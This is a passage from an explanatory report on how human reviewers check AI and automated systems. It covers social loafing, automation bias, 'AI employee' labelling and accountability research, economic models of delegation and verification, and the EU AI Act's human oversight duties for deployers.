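Second checkers cut back sharply in the 2022 non-blinded experiment but hardly at all in the 2024 one. Cymek suspects that the side jobs explain the difference, because people who are short of time have more reason to rely on a colleague. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this remains a guess, but it is a worrying one for the factory because the shift supervisor will rarely have only one task.

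The first checker's apparent reliability also matters. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) starts from the idea that people adjust their effort to how accurate they think the rest of a checking system is. Two later experiments that Cymek describes fit this idea. In one, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In the other, participants looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper part after a first inspector who had found only 66% of them. The experimenters told some participants that this inspector was highly experienced, but those participants found as many flaws as the ones who were told nothing about the inspector. Seeing the inspector's mistakes apparently outweighed the description.

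The better a factory's inspector is, the fewer mistakes the supervisor will expect to find, and the less carefully they may look. Hiding the inspector's decisions would remove the temptation to rely on them, but the supervisor would then have to repeat the whole inspection.

The participants in the 2016 and 2024 experiments were mostly students or other members of a university's pool of volunteers. Radiologists have much more training, and in many breast-screening programmes two of them read each mammogram. Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or a gain with too many false alarms. One found that blinded reading detected marginally more cancers than non-blinded reading, again with slightly more false alarms. But none of these studies measured how hard each radiologist searched, so they cannot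 show whether loafing reduced the benefit of the second reading.

### Checking after a robot

The experiment closest to the factory's circuit board checks used a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of boards. As in the mammogram task, the display blurred everything outside a small movable square. Some students worked alone. The others first watched an industrial robot arm photograph boards with a webcam, then checked images in which red marks surrounded the defects the robot had supposedly found.

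The robot only appeared to inspect the images. A script marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last block, leaving five for the students to find. Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and students working with the robot found 3.30. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, which seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

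The students with the robot seemed to try as hard as the students working alone. In the first three blocks, they spent as much time on each board and uncovered as much of it. Afterwards, they were just as likely to say that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students moved the square over the defects without paying full attention, much as some pilots have looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

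Social loafing may explain this, but so may the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss things that they rarely find. By the last block, the students working alone had come across dozens of defects, while those with the robot had looked at 240 boards without seeing a defect that the robot had missed. The students with the robot might have grown inattentive even if they weren't tempted to leave the work to it. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and a factory with a good inspection system would face both problems at once.

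In either case, the team did much better than a person alone. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed around 19. The robot's script missed five, of which students found 3.3 on average, leaving 1.7. If they had been as attentive as the students working alone, they would have left about 0.8. Students working with the robot therefore let through roughly twice as many defects as they would have with that level of attention, but still about nine-tenths fewer than students without a robot. A manager who wants fewer faulty boards should keep the robot, but will overestimate how many faults the human will catch if the prediction is based on tests of people working alone.

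Other studies of machine partners have had mixed results. Cymek and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which participants filled gift bags with cotton balls as quickly and accurately with a robot or human partner as alone, though they tended to report less effort with the robot. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (2021), Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues had 102 people solve a work task online with help from a text-based assistant. The researchers report that participants tended to loaf and to hand responsibility over to the assistant.

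### Crews and groups with a shared adviser

Skitka tested whether a second person protects against automation bias, since either person could notice that the machine is wrong. The test used the same simulated flight task in which students had missed events that an automated aid failed to announce. This time, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. Both crew members were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through.

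A second crew member made no significant difference. Across all the crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. The co-pilots' arithmetic may have distracted them, although real co-pilots have other duties too. Skitka did not record how often each person looked at the instruments, so loafing is a plausible but unproven explanation. A companion simulation at NASA found that automation bias persisted in crews of real pilots. It had no matching group of pilots flying alone, so it could not show how much the second pilot helped.

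Discussion does not necessarily make people more sceptical of a machine either. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. The study had 93 people working alone and 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

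The groups' answers matched the algorithm's 73% of the time, compared with 60% for individuals. When the algorithm was wrong, groups still agreed with it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, since a group can reach the same answer by its own reasoning, but the chat logs show some of the ways the algorithm influenced the discussion. Some groups opened with its prediction, and others used it to settle a disagreement, as when one participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine".

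Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, which is not a significant difference. The algorithm was right in only 57% of the cases in the pool, so following it more closely helped about as often as it hurt. Following a more accurate algorithm this closely would have improved the groups' results, but group members would still have needed each other's scepticism in the cases it got wrong.

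Chiang and colleagues also asked participants to divide up the credit or blame for each decision. After a correct decision, group members took less credit for themselves and gave more to the algorithm than individuals did, even after adjusting for the number of people sharing the credit. After a wrong decision, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the algorithm, even though the groups had deferred to it more.

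### Feeling less in control

Diffusion of responsibility is supposed to work through people's sense of their own part in what happens. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments that measured this sense, with 123 and 102 participants in the final analyses. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to stop it before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if nobody stopped it in time. In some rounds they had a partner called Bobby, a simple program that could also stop the circle.

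Participants' sense of control over the outcome, rated from 1 to 100, fell from 68.7 when they were alone to 63.5 with Bobby in the first experiment, and from 71.6 to 62.0 in the second. When Bobby only watched and could not act, the rating stayed at 69.7. The possibility of Bobby stepping in therefore seems to have mattered more than its presence. A doctoral thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, also found that people reported less control with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a computer program.

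Participants also acted less often with the program, Bobby, than without it. They stopped the circle in 68% of rounds rather than 82% in the first experiment, and in 66% rather than 83% in the second. Loafing doesn't explain the whole difference, because Bobby could act in 30% of rounds, and when it acted first the participant had nothing left to do.

An indirect measure gave the opposite result. People tend to underestimate the time between a deliberate action and its effect, and some psychologists treat this compression as a sign that people feel they caused the effect. Le and colleagues asked participants to hold down a key for as long as they thought the interval had lasted. Participants reproduced 98% of the true interval after acting alone and 91% after acting in rounds with Bobby in the first experiment, and 89% and 84% in the second. By this measure, people felt more like the cause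 of the effect when they had a partner. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the ratings, and some researchers think the compression reflects a belief that one event caused another, whether or not anybody intended it.

If both measures are sound, a person can feel that an action was their own and still feel less control over the result. A supervisor might deliberately sign a release form while thinking the outcome depends mostly on the inspection system.

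People's self-reports are also a poor guide to how well they check. In the 2016 control-room experiment, participants with a partner made a quarter fewer cross-checks but did not report significantly less motivation or a weaker feeling of liability. The students who worked with the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed but felt just as responsible as the others. Factory inspectors could therefore sincerely say they were still checking carefully while missing more defects than they used to.

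## What makes a reviewer check AI output carefully?

In the control-room experiments, people with a partner checked as often as people working alone if they expected feedback on their own results, so sharing a task doesn't necessarily make people careless. Researchers have also studied other influences on checking. The effect of what an organisation calls its AI system is uncertain, and expecting to answer for the result seems to help only under fairly narrow conditions. The burden of checking matters because a sensible reviewer may have little personal reason to make a check that the firm badly wants.

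### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now list AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions, on their organisation charts with names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. In the survey, 31% of managers said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, so the figures may not hold for managers in general.

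Wiles and colleagues imagine an agent called Heath Ledger that handles a firm's invoices. It matches each invoice to a purchase order and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve the payment. The technology could be the same as in an ordinary AI tool, but the manager now seems to be reviewing a subordinate's work. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People who make a mistake with a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if it had a name, they might come to believe that Steve made the mistake.

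To test this, the researchers gave managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers received budgets and human resources managers received job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but each was told, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

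The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors, with recall (*R*), the share of the errors that the reviewer finds:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A reviewer who flags everything has high recall but low precision, and one who flags only the most obvious error has the reverse, so neither scores well.

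Across all the managers, the name made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the "AI tool" label, and the "AI employee" label changed it by less than 0.01. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents already on the chart | "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
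|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review when a needless request cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Share of accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share of accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

These managers did not treat ALEX-3 like a human subordinate either. Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher when they thought a person had written the drafts than when the drafts were labeled as the work of an "AI tool". Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers put some of the responsibility on an "AI employee" even though nobody can discipline it. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

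Managers in the experiment earned money for asking for another reviewer if they had found fewer than half the errors, and lost money for asking if they had found most of them. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. They checked less well, but many of them made a sensible decision about whether they needed help. This is a kinder interpretation than the one Wiles gave HRD, which was that managers who asked for another review were "kicking it down the road". Their organisations would still have to pay for the second review, which could cancel out some of the time saved by using the agent.

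### How far to trust the result

If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, as in the survey, only about 60 such managers saw each label. The accuracy figures come from even fewer people, because 100 of the 813 did not submit a review. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 0.084 between managers with AI agents on their charts and the rest (standard error 0.039, p-value about 0.03). That is modest evidence in a study with many outcomes, some of which would probably look significant by chance. The evidence for escalation is stronger, while the shift in accountability is significant only at the 10% level.

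A result for a subgroup is more convincing if the researchers planned the comparison before seeing the data. The public part of the study's registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) lists the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included this comparison.

The researchers randomised the labels but not the organisations. Managers with AI agents on the organisation chart more often worked for very large firms, held less senior posts and used AI every week. Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they instead divided the sample by firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI. But the organisations could still differ in some other way. Perhaps the managers with agents on the chart had already worked with one that rarely made mistakes, and had learned from experience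 to read its drafts quickly.

The descriptions also gave the AI different histories. Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably trust a drafter with a six-month record more than a new one, whatever its title. A better test would give the tool and the employee the same history.

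Several press accounts left out most of these limits. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, as if this applied to everyone in the study. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) also gives 18% without mentioning the subgroup. The March 2026 draft of the paper gives a 16% fall in the F1 score (seven points, from 0.44), and HRD reports the same 16% from the July version. The 18% may refer to the share of errors found, which fell by about 19% in the March draft. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, more carefully reports that the differences across the whole sample were not significant.

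The experiment is therefore a reason for caution, particularly in organisations that already treat AI agents as staff, but it does not show that the word "employee" makes managers careless. The label also did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, so a company would lose little by avoiding it. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The experiment did not test this, because it never varied whether managers expected to answer for their reviews.

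### Expecting to answer for the result

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in two groups of people. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that automation bias fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites this later experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but warns that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people and may not apply to people working with machines.

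Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

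One possible explanation is that pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and their own lives depend on the flight, so an experimenter's request to justify their performance adds little. The request may matter more to students in a laboratory, who otherwise have almost nothing at stake. If so, telling an experienced factory inspector that they are accountable may achieve less than the student experiment suggests.

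The link between feeling accountable and checking more is also hard to interpret. The researchers looked for it only after the main test had failed, and they did not assign pilots to feel more or less accountable. Feeling accountable may have made the pilots check more, but conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots who had checked carefully may also have been more willing to say afterwards that they felt accountable. An airline or factory cannot count on producing the same feeling by adding a sentence to a job description.

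A 2023 experiment, *Check the box!*, gives some support to this doubt. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI system's recommendations. Those warned about possible system errors checked the information more intensively, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. This shows that reminding people of their duty may have little effect. The researchers deliberately tested responsibility and not accountability, so the experiment doesn't show what participants would have done if they had expected someone to question them about their choices.

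Warnings are not dependable either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study of doctors' prescribing software, notes that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had little success, including training people about the bias, letting them experience automation failures and prompting them to verify the output. The hiring experiment may have done better because its warning was fresh, or because its participants had more time than a busy doctor. Telling people to look harder may not help those who look at an error without taking it in, as some of the students working with the robot did.

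None of these accountability experiments used the AI agents that companies now put on their org charts. An experiment like the one by Wiles and colleagues could test accountability with such agents by giving every manager the same "AI employee" and telling only some of them that they would have to explain their reviews afterwards.

### When accountability improves judgement

Accountability can also make people's judgement worse. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. They must not know what their audience wants to hear, and they need to believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how they reached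 their judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who have to justify a decision to someone whose views they know can easily agree with that person instead of thinking. If the plant manager obviously wants every batch out by five o'clock, a supervisor who answers to that manager may check less carefully than one who answers to nobody. Timing also matters, because people who have already committed to a decision tend to look for reasons they were right. A supervisor who first hears about a review after signing the release form will probably defend the decision to sign. One who knows about the review beforehand, and cannot guess what the reviewer will ask, has a reason to look for problems while they can still be fixed.

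Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and that the useful ones take patience to design. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a report on American intelligence agencies, calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing reforms in controlled field trials. Pressure on analysts to answer for past mistakes could, for example, make them too eager to avoid repeating the last one.

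### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish between holding people accountable for how they work and for the results. Under process accountability, a factory supervisor would have to explain how they checked a batch, and under outcome accountability, why it turned out well or badly. The difference can change behaviour considerably. In an experiment by Pitesa and Thau, described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, people made simulated investments on behalf of others. Those who expected to explain the outcome took more risks that would benefit themselves at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain how they had decided.

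When errors are rare, outcomes are a particularly poor guide to how carefully a reviewer checks. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 1% of documents, and one reviewer signs 50 of them without reading any. There is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none contains an error. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets one through in only 0.2% of documents, so the chance of a clean record over 50 documents is about 90% (0.998⁵⁰). A manager who sees two clean records after 50 documents cannot tell which reviewer is which. If only outcomes count, the careless reviewer will probably go undetected for some time, and may sincerely conclude that reading the documents is unnecessary.

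Process accountability has its own weakness, since a completed checklist is no better proof of careful review than a signature. Judging people by results can work well when there are enough results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than people held accountable for their reasoning. They had many questions on which to learn from their mistakes. A reviewer who finds one AI error in a hundred documents, and never hears about the errors they missed, has far less to learn from.

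It therefore seems sensible to ask reviewers about their process in individual cases, and to judge their results over hundreds of cases. The plant manager might occasionally pick a released batch at random and ask the supervisor to explain why it was fit for release. This works better if the manager also picks batches that turned out well, because a supervisor who has to explain only the failures is effectively being held responsible for outcomes.

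### Doing the work, delegating it or checking it

People may also skip checks because checking takes effort and somebody else bears most of the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen even if workers are rational, understand the AI system's abilities and feel no special deference to machines.

In their model, a worker gives a task to an AI system with probability *D* and otherwise does it by hand. The worker succeeds by hand with probability *h*, and the AI system succeeds with probability *a*. After delegating, the worker can put effort into checking, which gives a probability *q* of detecting an error if there is one. More effort raises *q*, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before. A worker who detects an error does the task again by hand. The probability that the task ends in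 success is

(1 − *D*)*h* + *D*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*qh*].

The first part covers tasks done by hand. The part in square brackets covers delegated tasks, which succeed either because the AI system got them right or because the worker caught and corrected its error.

The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task. At any given level of checking, each equal increase in delegation (*D*) changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. If delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better still, so the worker delegates either every task or none. The worker can therefore do the work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate with some checking.

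A tiny change in circumstances can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the firm gains 14 and loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. If the worker is so bad at detecting the AI system's errors that checking is not worth the effort, working by hand gives an average of 4.5 units (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6), minus the effort. Delegating without checking gives an average of 3.1 units and takes no effort, so the worker will delegate if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort.

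The firm loses more from failures than the worker does and, in this illustration, only 30% of the worker's effort counts against the firm's payoff. If working by hand takes 1.3 units of effort, the worker does so and the firm gets about 7.1 units. If it takes 1.5, the worker delegates and the firm gets 4.9. When the task is slightly more tiring, the worker makes a choice that is reasonable for them, but the firm loses nearly a third of the value of the work.

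Improving the AI system can lower the success rate in the same way. Suppose the task takes 1.2 units of effort by hand. If the AI system is right 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the firm buys a system that is right 70% of the time, delegating becomes attractive enough that the worker stops doing the task by hand, and the success rate falls to 70%. The rate falls because the worker is still better than the system. Once the system is better than the worker, even unchecked delegation raises the success rate, although careful checking could raise it further.

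Training in checking can also backfire if it stops too soon. In the original illustration, delegation is as accurate as working by hand only if the worker catches at least 38% of the AI's errors. A worker who learns to catch 26% may slightly prefer delegating with light checking to working by hand, which lowers the success rate from 75% to about 72%. More training would take the worker past 38% and make delegation better for everyone. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can widen the gap between workers who are good at checking and those who are not, even if both are equally good at the task itself.

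The abrupt switches depend partly on the assumption that each further delegated task is as attractive as the last. When Huang and colleagues assume instead that heavy delegation increasingly reduces the worker's payoff, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes more gradual. Workers may still delegate too much, and this risk grows if they overestimate the AI system or are short of time. The model does not include habit, pride in one's work or a wish to please the boss, any of which could make a person check more or less than they would if they considered only their own payoff.

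Huang and colleagues also show how a firm could estimate the model's quantities from its own records. As an illustration, not a test of the model, they use data on doctors who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. One doctor spent about a third less time on each case with the AI system's help and, by their calculation, detected only 9% of its errors. But the estimate comes from just 38 cases. The AI system got 14 completely right alone and the doctor got 15 completely right with its help, so one fewer correct case would have made the estimate zero. It would take many more cases to learn how well any one doctor checks.

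### When is a check worth it?

A simpler rule captures much of the conflict between a reviewer and a firm. A check is worth making if

error rate × chance of detecting the error × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 1% of documents, a reviewer who checks catches 80% of those errors, and each check takes $5 worth of the reviewer's time and effort. If an undetected error costs the reviewer $100, perhaps through a smaller bonus, checking saves them an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.80 per document. If the same error costs the firm $5,000, checking saves the firm an average of $40 per document. Checking is therefore worth $5 to the firm but not to the reviewer.

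The conflict depends on the error rate:

| AI error rate | Average saving to the reviewer | Average saving to the firm | For whom is a $5 check worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.00 | $400 | Both |
| 1% | $0.80 | $40 | Only the firm |
| 0.1% | $0.08 | $4 | Neither |

With these figures, when the error rate is between 0.125% and 6.25%, the firm wants the reviewer to check but the reviewer has no selfish reason to. Above that range, reviewers have their own reason to check, so a bad AI system gets careful review without extra incentives. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches a similar conclusion, that organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as those systems fail less often. At an error rate of 1%, an undetected error would have to cost the reviewer $625 to make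 checking worthwhile for them. At 0.1%, it would have to cost them $6,250, which is more than the firm loses.

Sharing the task further weakens the reviewer's incentive to check. If the reviewer expects a colleague to catch 80% of whatever they miss, their own check saves them only $0.16 on average. It still saves the firm $8, so the firm would want both to check. An "AI employee" label could have a similar effect if it leads reviewers to expect less of the blame for an error. Reviewers act on the loss they expect, which may be smaller than the one they would face.

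The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts and the other documents did respond to costs. With the "AI tool" label, 98% of those without AI agents on their charts asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when a needless request would cost them money. These figures measure whether managers asked somebody else to check, not how carefully they checked the work themselves, and the version with a penalty also rewarded necessary requests. Still, the result suggests that almost everyone will request a second review if it is free, including people who could have finished the job themselves.

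A firm can close the gap by changing any of the quantities in the rule. It could raise the penalty for each missed error, but a $625 penalty for missing something that occurs once in a hundred documents might lead people to reject anything doubtful or hide their mistakes. Cheaper checks avoid that problem. If showing the relevant evidence beside each AI-written claim cut the cost of a check from $5 to 50 cents, the reviewer in the example would have a reason to check even with only $100 at stake.

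The firm could also pay reviewers for checking. In the model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding visible checking makes more workers check what they delegate, and AI lowers the quality of their work in fewer cases. In the simpler example, a reward of slightly more than $4.20 per check would be enough, and the firm would still come out about $35 ahead on each document. However, a firm can more easily see that a reviewer has opened a document than that they have thought about it. If the firm rewards reviewers for every document they open, they may click through without reading. They would have to read to earn a reward for finding errors, including a few that the firm has planted.

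## When does the law require an organisation to name a human supervisor?

Most organisations that assign somebody to check an AI system do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act will make this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Organisations will have to assign the work to people, but the Act does not clearly require them to record those people's names. The factory's board-inspection system will probably fall outside the rule, but other systems in the same building may be covered.

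### The vendor's duty and the factory's duty

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider, usually the vendor, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
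- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Staying aware of automation bias may not help much, since earlier attempts to reduce the bias through training had little success. The other abilities depend heavily on design. The vendor can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the vendor should decide on these measures before selling the system.

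A vendor can supply a stop button, but the deployer has to give the factory's employees permission to press it. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. "Natural persons" means human beings, not companies, so on a literal reading a memo giving the task to "the quality department" would not be enough. An inspector who needs the plant manager's consent to stop the system also seems to lack the required authority.

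Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff to carry out the vendor's oversight measures. A factory could use one supervisor per shift, a rota or a central team. The factory must monitor the system. It must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. If the shift supervisor can see the problem but only the plant manager can suspend the system, the factory needs a quick way to get the manager's decision.

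The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The word "separately" rules out a shared signature, but the Act does not expressly bar the second person from knowing the first person's answer. In some experiments, second checkers who could see a reliable partner's answers looked less carefully.

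### Which workplace systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment and worker management. Worker management covers systems intended to make decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Some listed systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, but the vendor must document why.

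Having a manager make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a human makes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this is because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. The rules require human involvement in high-risk systems, so adding it can't exempt a system from them.

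This could surprise the factory. Recording what each inspector catches and misses may keep inspectors attentive, but an AI system intended to evaluate inspectors from those records would be used to manage workers. If the factory adapted its inspection system to do this, it could take on the vendor's duties as well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that this can happen to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

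The product route has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the first condition. Systems used solely for quality control unrelated to safety are not safety components, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its purpose.

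The European Commission uses household gas appliances to illustrate the difference. Software that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure would cause discomfort or a higher bill.

An ordinary faulty circuit board leads to a complaint and a refund, and the Commission does not count purely financial loss or damage to reputation as danger. Classification is harder if the board goes into a heater and could start a fire. The inspection system is arguably not a safety component of the heater, because the Commission describes a safety component as part of the regulated product, and the inspection system stays in the factory. But the Commission also counts a missed fault as a failure of the system, which supports the opposite reading. A factory that makes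 such boards would be wise to get the vendor's classification in writing.

Parliament and the Council have moved machinery to the part of the product list where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to a robot merely because AI performs one of its safety functions. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect several provisions of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. Makers of such machines will therefore have to design them for human oversight, but the factory's matching duty to assign a competent overseer appears to no longer apply. General workplace safety law still applies.

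Different AI systems in one factory could therefore fall under different rules. The gas and collision examples come from *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* by datalawgy. The table is based on the assumption that both products need an independent assessment.

| AI system | Likely classification | Must the factory assign overseers under Article 26? |
|---|---|---|
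| Inspects boards for ordinary faults | Not high-risk | No |
| Scores inspectors' performance | High-risk use | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Identifies passers-by from a watch list | High-risk use | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with two people to verify each match |
| Monitors gas where there is a risk of explosion | Safety component | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Stops a robot before it hits someone | Safety component of machinery | Not directly |

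The original dates were August 2026 for high-risk uses and August 2027 for products. Parliament and the Council postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

If a vendor first put a system on the EU market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and later units of the same model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using a worker-monitoring system bought in 2026 without any duty under Article 26, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change the design. That condition may be hard to meet for a product that is updated often.

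### What the Act leaves open

Article 26 does not specify whether the deployer must record the overseer's name. Article 12 suggests that it need not, because there legislators explicitly required biometric identification systems to log the identity of the people who verified each match. But a factory would struggle to prove that it had assigned a competent person if it could not say who that person was. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma, a consultant, gives advice on good evidence that is more specific than the Act, and recommends keeping a record of the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them intervene and where they escalate a problem. Sharma assessed about a dozen companies and reports that they often point to an organisation chart instead of such a record.

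The Act also does not limit how many systems one person may oversee, whereas American nuclear regulations set minimum numbers of licensed operators. But the Act's requirement that supervisors have the necessary competence and support must imply some limit. If each system raises two alerts an hour and each alert takes six minutes to investigate, five systems fill the whole hour. Someone assigned eight systems could not investigate every alert, however well trained. Because the Act sets no number, a regulator would have to argue this from the facts of the case.

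Under the Act, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The Act does not create a fine for the individual overseer. An employee who oversees a system for their employer is not the deployer, although a self-employed person using the system professionally would be. National employment, civil and criminal law could still make a careless overseer personally liable, and this may vary by country.

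It is also unclear how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can establish that the factory has trained its supervisor and provided a stop button. An auditor would have to do something like plant errors to learn whether the supervisor notices them. The Commission has not yet published guidelines on Article 26, which may settle some of these questions.

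EU guidance for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models is more detailed about roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers that follow the code must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, which Article 26 describes only as "the necessary support".

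### Three other legal designs

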